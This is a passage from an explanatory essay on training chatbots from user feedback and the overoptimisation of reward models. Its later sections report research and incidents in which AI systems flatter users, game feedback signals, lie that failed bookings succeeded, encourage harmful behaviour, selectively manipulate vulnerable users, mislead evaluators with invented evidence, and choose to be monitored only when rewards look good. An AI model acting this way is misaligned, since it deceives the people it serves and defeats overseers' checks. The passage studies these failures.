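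The researchers only calculated what the third feed would contain, and nobody used it. Its tweets had to come from a pool of about 20, around half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also answered questions about roughly 20 tweets in a row, so tiredness may have affected their answers even though the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

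Milli and colleagues also tried favouring tweets without hostility to the other side when users had given two tweets the same answer. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side. The tie-breaking rule was based on the researchers' own view of what a good feed should contain.

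## Whether a model can predict the judgement without asking the person

Surveys reach only a few users, so a company would like to know what the others would have answered. If state and action determined the judgement, a model trained on enough answers could predict the rest, and the company could eventually stop asking. Models predict people's judgements better than chance, but they make many mistakes. Better models would remove some of these mistakes, but others occur because the judgement depends on facts about the person that no model receives.

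### A reward that nobody observes

In the extreme case, the system never observes its reward. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that such a reward is in general unlearnable. It can be unlearnable even if the system knows exactly what its actions do and none of them causes irreversible harm.

Suppose a chatbot can write formal or friendly replies, and either all customers like only the formal ones or all customers like only the friendly ones. The chatbot's observations are the same in both cases, so it can't learn from experience which is true. Someone who knew the customers' taste would get a reward of 1 per reply, while the chatbot would average 0.5, however long it runs. The company could plug in its best guess, which values each kind of reply at 0.5, but this would hide the loss because every policy would look equally good.

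Kosoy's solution is to consider only rewards that make some observable difference. Kosoy proves that for any such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. The experiment may use a lot of resources or be destructive. In one illustration, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the shutter reveals the number of paperclips, but also sends the machinery out of control and ruins them, so the machine has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and check occasionally. In another, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball perfectly, but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier.

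Asking a customer is an experiment of this kind, so satisfaction is not hopeless in Kosoy's sense. The robot's problem also applies to chatbots, because a complete record of the conversation isn't enough to learn from until somebody has judged at least a few conversations.

### A reward that the system sees some of the time

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies the more common case in which feedback is only sometimes available. Its example is a household robot whose owner objects when it spills water. When the owner is out, the robot hears no objection, but the spill is just as bad. In the formal model, the environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate process called the monitor determines whether the robot sees it. The robot has to maximise the total of all rewards, seen and unseen, minus any penalty for monitoring.

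The number a system uses for a missing reward can change which behaviour looks best. Suppose the system can travel back and forth between A and B, earning +2 one way and −10 the other, or between B and C, earning +1 and −1. The second route is better, because a round trip earns 0 instead of −8. But if the system can choose when to be monitored and counts a missing reward as 0, it can ask for monitoring only when it is about to earn the +2. A round trip between A and B then appears to earn 2.

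Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling missing rewards on three small grids, where reaching the goal added 1 to the reward, some squares subtracted 10 and monitoring subtracted 0.2 per step. A system that counted missing rewards as 0 crossed the penalty squares when the monitor was off. A system that learned only from visible rewards kept using the monitor despite the penalty, and on the hardest grid it moved at random when the monitor was off. The only method that found the best policy on all three grids kept a running average of the visible rewards for each state and action, and used that average whenever the reward was missing.

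They prove that this method eventually finds an optimal policy under three conditions. The system must be able to keep returning to every situation, it must sometimes see the reward for every state and action, and every reward it sees must be correct. The running average is a very simple reward model. It can stand in for the owner because the owner's opinion of a spill doesn't depend on being at home.

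A company would struggle to meet these conditions, because some kinds of customer never answer surveys and some answers are careless. Even if the company met every condition, the method would still give the late-parcel reply an average of 3.5.

Almost every conversation is also new, so a company can't keep a separate average for each one and needs a model that generalises. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested this kind of generalisation with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one, but it saw these rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network trained on the left half predicted rewards about equally well in the right half, and the robot watered the plants there properly.

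The researchers then added cacti to the right half only. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, but the robot never observed that penalty, so it watered cacti about as often as the other plants.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tended to differ for unfamiliar plants, and the robot chose its behaviour using the most pessimistic of ten models drawn at random. In a room with several new kinds of plant, it cut its watering of the kind it had previously watered most to about a fifth of the earlier rate, without neglecting the familiar plants.

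In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025) prove that a cautious system can find the policy with the best worst case even if it never sees some rewards. In their example, a system can collect gold bars, or it can go left and reach either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, without ever finding out which. A cautious system takes the gold. Similarly, a company could send a safe, standard reply to the kinds of customer who never give feedback. The company still wouldn't know what those customers want, but the reply would limit the harm from not knowing.

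### Working out what a reaction means

Many customers who ignore a survey still react to a reply by writing "thanks", rephrasing the question or leaving. Designers usually decide in advance which reactions count as good. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), Xie, Langford and colleagues asked whether a system could learn which reactions are good without anyone labelling them. One of their examples is a prosthetic arm that has to adapt to its user's control signals.

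In each round, the system sees a context x, takes an action a and receives a reaction y. A hidden reward r is 1 if the person liked the action and 0 otherwise. The system learns a policy π together with a decoder ψ, which uses each reaction to estimate r as a number between 0 and 1.

The system can't simply maximise the decoded reward, because a decoder that interpreted every reaction as praise would always get the highest score. It instead maximises its improvement over a policy that it knows to be bad, such as acting at random. Xie and colleagues show that this improvement equals:

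[V(π) − V(bad)] × Δψ

Here V is the share of a policy's actions that people like. Δψ is the decoder's average output when people are pleased minus its average output when they aren't. This difference is 1 for a perfect decoder, 0 for a decoder that treats all reactions alike, and −1 for one that gets every reaction backwards.

Suppose a chatbot has ten possible replies and each customer likes exactly one. Random replies succeed 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A system that always avoids the right reply and mistakes complaints for thanks, and vice versa, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The system can therefore identify the correct interpretation by its higher score. With only two replies, random choice succeeds half the time and both interpretations score 0.5, so the system can't tell thanks from complaints.

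The method therefore needs three assumptions:

- Reactions carry some information about the hidden reward.
- Once we know the hidden reward, the context and action tell us nothing more about the reaction.
- The bad policy rarely pleases anyone.

In a test of the idea, the system had to name handwritten digits. After each answer, it received a picture of a 1 if the answer was right or a 0 if it was wrong, but it wasn't told what these pictures meant. After training on 60,000 examples, it named 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a system that received the true reward.

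Sorting the reactions into groups wouldn't generally be enough to tell which group means a right answer. Suppose a right answer produces a picture of a 7 and a wrong answer produces any other digit. Random answers are right a tenth of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often and their frequencies don't distinguish the 7. But the 7 is the only digit that becomes much more common when the system changes how it answers.

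The second assumption is the least plausible for conversation. A customer pleased with a refund will probably write something different from one pleased with a delivery date. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows the reaction to depend on the action as well as the reward, but still not on the context.

The original method can also mistake a rare sign of distress for praise, because it treats any reaction that random actions rarely produce as the goal. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that shakes only when a lawnmower frightens it. A later version distinguishes good, neutral and bad outcomes, and can learn that a wagging tail means pleasure in a dog and anger in a cat. In a test on image recommendations at Microsoft, it got as much positive feedback as a reward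 that engineers had refined over years, and less negative feedback. However, someone still has to label a few reactions so that it can tell good outcomes from bad ones.

Learning from reactions could give a company information about many customers who skip its surveys. But if both parcel customers write "OK, thanks" and leave, no decoder can detect that one of them is unhappy.

### How often people agree, and how often models match them

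People's inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%). The sample is small, and a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a disagreement.

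If a person makes the same choice twice 68% of the time, the highest accuracy a model could reach is somewhere between 68% and 80%, leaving ties aside. Suppose the person has a favourite in every pair and chooses it 80% of the time. They will repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and a model that always predicts the favourite will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the person is certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random for the rest. They will again repeat their choice 68% of the time, but the best possible model will be right only 36% + 32% = 68% of the time.

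Different people can agree with each other about as often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. After correcting for chance, they agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. A model that wrote criteria for each question matched the human preference in 65.7% of new pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound and concludes that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. By the calculation above, though, the limit for predicting one expert's choice could be as high as 83%, which would leave much more room for a better model.

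*DualEval* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models can improve. It tested two reward models on the same pairs of answers, using only pairs with a clear human winner:

| Subject | Pairs | Developers' own model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Human inconsistency can't explain the difference between the two models, because both had to predict the same human choices. A company that used the public model for coding might have concluded that people's judgements were nearly unpredictable, when a better model could predict almost three quarters of them.

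A model's accuracy also depends on whose judgements it has to match. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on 10,461 pairs of answers. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked the six AI models that wrote the answers in the same order. With ten models, similar disagreement would change the order 86% of the time. Individual differences can cancel out in an average, so a company may be able to tell which of two very different chatbots its customers prefer long before it can predict any one customer's judgement.

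### How much does behaviour add?

Comparisons by paid raters leave out what real users do after they read an answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, used this behaviour to predict satisfaction with AI overviews, the machine-written summaries that search engines show above ordinary results. The first of their two datasets came from a laboratory, where 31 participants made 554 queries and rated each summary from 1 to 5. The second covered 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who had rated the summary in a pop-up questionnaire.

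The records show how long the summary and the ordinary results were on screen, which results the user opened, and what the user searched for next. This behaviour is harder to interpret than it was before summaries existed. Spending a long time on a web page used to suggest the search had gone well. Now it may mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it answered the question and made the user curious about something else. The researchers therefore had a language model first interpret each action using the query, the summary and the page the user had opened, and then predict the rating.

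To measure what each kind of information contributed, they removed one at a time. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and the average error in points on the five-point scale. These results come from a general-purpose language model without special training:

| Information | Correlation, search engine | Error, search engine | Correlation, laboratory | Error, laboratory |
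|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.41 | 1.16 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Without behaviour | 0.35 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Without the summary's text | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.17 | 1.17 |

Adding behaviour clearly improves the predictions, but not by much. It raised the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line prediction can account for, from about 12% to 17% for the search engine and from 8% to 16% in the laboratory. The gain looks smaller compared with the best rival methods that ignored behaviour. In the laboratory, the best such method had an average error of 0.89 points, against 0.86 for the model that used behaviour, and this difference could be due to chance.

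Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller language model on 5,271 of the search engine's queries and tested it on the other 1,318. The correlation rose to 0.46 and the average error fell to 1.08 points. They didn't train a version without behaviour, so we don't know how much behaviour contributed to this result.

Even the trained model left almost four fifths of the variation unexplained. Nobody rated the same summary twice, so the study can't show how much of this came from the model's limitations, from missing facts or from users who would have given a different rating on another day. The model also had no data on how its test users had rated earlier summaries. A search engine that kept such a history could account for a person who rarely gives more than a 3, which might improve its predictions considerably.

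Behaviour comes too late to help choose the summary, but it can help to fill in missing ratings for later training.

### When a user says what is wrong

Some users explain what they dislike. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether these comments contain anything that a language model couldn't work out alone. They used software to find complaints and corrections in real conversations, then had a large and a small model revise 1,000 of the criticised answers, both with and without the user's feedback. A stronger model checked whether each revision addressed the problem.

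The researchers also created answers with known errors. In one, a command to delete inactive users' accounts omitted the word "inactive", so it would have deleted every user's account. The feedback on these answers was artificial and explained how to correct each error.

Finally, they took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked an LLM judge which revision was better. The judge didn't see the feedback:

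| Answers | Model that revised them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Planted errors | Large | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors | Small | 43% | 78% | 81% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so the other 66% of cases may include ties as well as choices of the unfixed answer. It still failed to recognise most of the large model's successful corrections in real conversations. Earlier work, including *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had found that automatic evaluation favoured revisions made without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback was useful and the evaluation was flawed.

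The figures for real conversations are approximate. A model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and when people reviewed 63 of its decisions, their agreement with it was weak (kappa 0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been mistakes in the model's decisions. The model was also asked whether the revision addressed the user's comment, which favours revisions written with that comment in view.

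The results for planted errors are more reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong and human agreement was much higher (0.81). Even so, the judge failed to choose the large model's corrected answer 45% of the time. Judges did worse on errors that a model of similar ability couldn't fix without help. A company that uses such a judge to predict what users would say may therefore miss the complaints it most needs to hear about.

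### What a better model could recover

The table shows that whether users supply something a model can't detect depends on the model, although the title of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' paper suggests that they do. In real conversations, the large model fixed 70% of problems without feedback, while the small model fixed only 53% with it. For planted errors, the figures were 86% and 78%. The large model could find much of what users had to tell the small one, and a still better model would presumably find more.

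This is partly because the researchers had a model filter out matters of personal taste, so that the remaining feedback would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model kept only 47.9% of the feedback. In one example of the kind they excluded, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. The first recipe was a good answer to the question, and even a perfect model couldn't have known from the request that this user wanted a vegan one.

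A model could use this information next time if the company had recorded it, just as it could use the parcel customer's deadline once the customer had mentioned it. Recording everything still wouldn't make the predictions perfect, because people sometimes change their answers within three days for no reason that anyone could have recorded.

A company can roughly measure how much a better model might gain. It could ask experienced support staff to read transcripts and predict which of two replies each customer preferred, and ask some customers the same question twice. Suppose the company's model is right 65% of the time, the staff are right 75% of the time, and customers repeat their own choice 90% of the time. The transcripts then contain enough information for the model to gain at least ten percentage points. Customers are consistent enough that predictions could be right at least 90% of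 the time, which is at least 15 points better than the staff. Some of that gap may come from clues in the transcripts that the staff missed, and the company would have to ask customers about the rest.

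## What happens when a system is trained to raise the predicted judgement

A company that can predict its customers' judgements fairly well can train its chatbot to raise the predicted scores. But the company will have tested the reward model that makes these predictions on replies the chatbot was already writing. Training makes the chatbot write different replies and favours those with the highest predicted scores, including any that the reward model scores too highly.

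Suppose a reward model scores 999 replies in 1,000 correctly and gives the other one an absurdly high score. If a company tests the model on random pairs of replies, only 0.2% of the pairs will contain a faulty score, so the model will look almost perfect. But if a chatbot writes 1,000 possible replies to a customer and sends the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a faulty score, in which case the customer gets a wrongly scored reply. With 5,000 possible replies, the chance is over 99%.

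Ordinary small errors do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a predicted score that equals the true score plus an independent random error. If both follow bell curves centred on 0, a reply with a predicted score of x has an average true score of:

x × Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(error)]

If the two variances are equal, a reply with a predicted score of 4 has a true score of only 2 on average, but choosing replies with higher predicted scores still improves the true score. The true score falls only if the errors are worse among the replies with the highest predicted scores, as in the one-in-a-thousand example.

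### Rising predictions and falling quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far a reward model's score can be raised before quality falls. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then raised the score that a smaller model gave, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score is kept. With both methods, the predicted score kept rising, while the true score rose to a peak and then fell.

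Two formulas described the true score well:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the same measure of distance that RLHF's drift penalty uses. The number α sets how quickly the true score improves at first, and β sets how quickly that improvement slows and then reverses. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest true score, 1.25, at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting score at d = 5. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers and losing the whole gain takes about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can drift much further, because each step starts from where the last one ended.

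More comparisons and larger reward models both improved the true score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better true score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A company that uses either method still has to find where the true score peaks. The predicted score keeps rising past that point, so the company needs fresh judgements of the replies that the chatbot now writes.

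These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now outdated, but the pattern isn't limited to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How much training the labels can support

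Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, every possible answer has a true value drawn independently from the same bell curve. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about any others, so the most the system can do is find the best of those 2M. The highest of N draws from a bell curve rises only about as fast as √(2 ln N), measured in standard deviations. The distance from the starting model, measured by the divergence K, also limits the gain, to √(2K) standard deviations. Together these give a rough law:

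gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

If K is smaller than ln M, the developer has paid for labels that training doesn't use. If ln M is smaller, further training brings no improvement and risks a decline. Because of the logarithm, the attainable gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles ln M, which raises the attainable gain by about 41% (a factor of √2). Going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it by less than 4%.

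Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth, up to 300,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The close fit is a little surprising because real reward models generalise to answers nobody compared, which the theory rules out. The experiments included random errors in the labels, but a model still supplied the truth, so the results don't cover people who change their standards or judge without the relevant facts.

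### Training a chatbot to get hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on a signal from its users, who could press and hold a reply to add a heart. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. Users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

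Only about 0.1% of replies got a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, raised the proportion with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to use a reply and up to ten earlier turns to predict whether the reply would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten chatbot versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version brought in live tests. But developers hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts, so the test covered only ordinary outputs.

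Han and colleagues then trained three versions on a mixture of rewards. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, and they differed in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
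| Change in predicted score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in actual hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The moderate version's increase is much less certain, plausibly anywhere from under 1% to about 19%.

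Both new versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version also said goodbye for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart.

Gao and colleagues' reward models became wrong about the judgement they were supposed to predict, whereas Meta's users gave more hearts, roughly as predicted. The main failure was treating hearts as satisfaction, which a more accurate predictor of hearts wouldn't correct. The live test counted hearts but didn't establish whether people came back more often, even though return visits were one of the reasons for choosing hearts.

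Mixing in other rewards gave only partial protection. In a weighted sum, enough extra hearts can outweigh a loss of helpfulness, and the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful, but they didn't test this. Christakopoulou and colleagues' recommender used a similar rule, giving no reward for engagement with items whose predicted satisfaction fell below a threshold. A threshold prevents extra hearts from making up for low helpfulness, but a system can then exploit the helpfulness score.

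### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

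OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that users' feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable replies.

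A small change in the weights of a mixture of rewards can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs-up reward scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank reply scores higher overall by 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.01, so training now favours it. OpenAI's accounts give no weights and no test of each change by itself, so the thumbs-up reward's contribution is unknown.

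OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. No evaluation that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Their response was weak evidence that the update was safe, because the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model exploit people's liking for agreement, a trial based partly on those ratings will count the exploitation as an improvement.

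Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial for volunteers, and give more weight to the opinions of people who try a model by hand. It also committed to blocking releases over problems of personality or deception even when the user trial looks good. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but neither account reports any results from them.

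### Meta's social chatbots

Meta has also published a detailed record of a company's attempts to use several user signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was engagement, so success in this project doesn't necessarily mean that users were more satisfied. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. The developers also built models to predict five things a user might do after a reply:

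- continue the conversation within ten minutes
- add a heart
- add a thumbs-up
- add a thumbs-down
- write feedback about the reply

Predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better, but Nie and colleagues concluded that the user-signal models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the answer that followed a clarifying question rather than to the question itself, so the model came to favour long answers over questions. Users also gave many thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The share of positive reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict reactions from the topic alone. The models also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy earlier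 in the conversation.

Clarifying questions would be especially hard for the parcel company to reward correctly. Asking whether the customer has a deadline might be the most useful step the chatbot can take, but any thumbs-up will go to the next message.

Training went too far with the twelfth version. A reward model based on users' conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day live test, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged hardly changed. The replies also contained far more emojis. *CharacterFlywheel* cites this failure as a reason not to use predicted user signals directly, but doesn't make clear whether they were part of this version's reward.

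The developers now keep reward-model win rates below 65% and aim for about 60%. They followed this rule for the next three versions, and engagement rose again. The safeguard is easy to apply, but three versions are a small test, and the developers changed other things at the same time. The safe limit for another chatbot could be quite different.

Nie and colleagues also found evidence for collecting fresh human labels. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons of fixed conversations, but on only 57.2% of October's and 55.8% of November's. When the annotators held their own chats with the characters, the same model did no better than chance on the later comparisons. After the developers added the new comparisons to the training data, the December model agreed with annotators on 73.5% to 75.4% of each batch of fixed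 conversations. Aouad and colleagues' law suggests that extra labels add little, but it concerns more labels of the same kind. Labels for what the chatbot and its users are doing now may help much more than the same number of old ones.

The developers still use predictions of whether a user will continue or give a thumbs-up, but only to help select good training examples. The language model writes several replies, the predicted scores help pick the best one, and the chatbot later learns to imitate it. This limits how far training can push the chatbot towards higher scores, because it can only imitate replies that a model has already produced. Nie and colleagues call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning "an open research question".

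The problem remains much the same in late 2026. Aouad and colleagues' law, published in September, can help a developer judge how far to train, and Meta's limit on win rates can indicate that training has gone too far. These methods help developers stop in time, but they don't make it safe to maximise thumbs-ups or hearts.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Users differ in what they reward, and a chatbot may learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users, since it would have been unethical to try it on real ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and repeated a simple cycle. The chatbot talked to users played by another language model, the users gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers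 trained the chatbot on the results. They used four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking | Apparent success, since the user couldn't see errors | To lie that a booking had worked, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks and nudge the user to try it |
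| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded good advice. When only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave it to them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did this even when the information didn't say that those users were gullible.

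Targeting follows from maximising the reward, because a chatbot scores higher by giving each type of user what they reward than by treating everyone alike. This makes it risky to add facts about the evaluator to the state. A company might record customers' histories so that its chatbot can offer refunds to the right people, but the same records could help the chatbot find the customers who are easiest to mislead.

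Targeting is hard to detect from averages. If the chatbot misbehaves with one user in 50, someone who reads 20 random conversations has a one in three chance of seeing an example. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with a group of users of whom 2% were vulnerable.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, but even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot in the therapy setting remained harmful. Its scores on the standard tests still improved, which could have reassured a developer who relied on them. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned a subtler tactic, asking whether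 the user really wanted to make the trip.

The experiments are good evidence that this kind of feedback can teach a chatbot to manipulate people selectively. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Their case depends on a small group of real users giving similar feedback, which seems likely enough among people who want approval for a decision they have already made.

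### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people as evaluators. The model either answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, or wrote a short program. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare people's approval with actual correctness. The 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

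For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators usually wrote only a few simple tests themselves. The table shows the change in approval of all answers and the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

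| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved correctness, but afterwards the model backed up wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators put in as much effort as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward, the model gave more correct answers and misled people much less often.

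A later check of the code casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that training used only a short opening section of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage. So the system usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward could only favour answers that sounded right.

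Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer model that could read whole passages and reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the information that the original setup lacked, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages seem to explain why the original system didn't learn to answer correctly, and the change of model may explain part of the remaining difference.

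The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two versions. They found that the programming task had cut off about a third of its problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code. Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users, and the critics accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens when developers give both models the information they need.

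The flawed version may still fairly represent some user feedback. A customer told that a parcel will arrive on Thursday usually can't check the courier's records, so a thumbs-up at that point depends on how the reply sounds. If the chatbot can't see the records either, training will favour confident promises. Giving the chatbot and the evaluator the facts is therefore itself a remedy, and the repeated experiment suggests that it can have a large effect.

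### Waiting for the outcome

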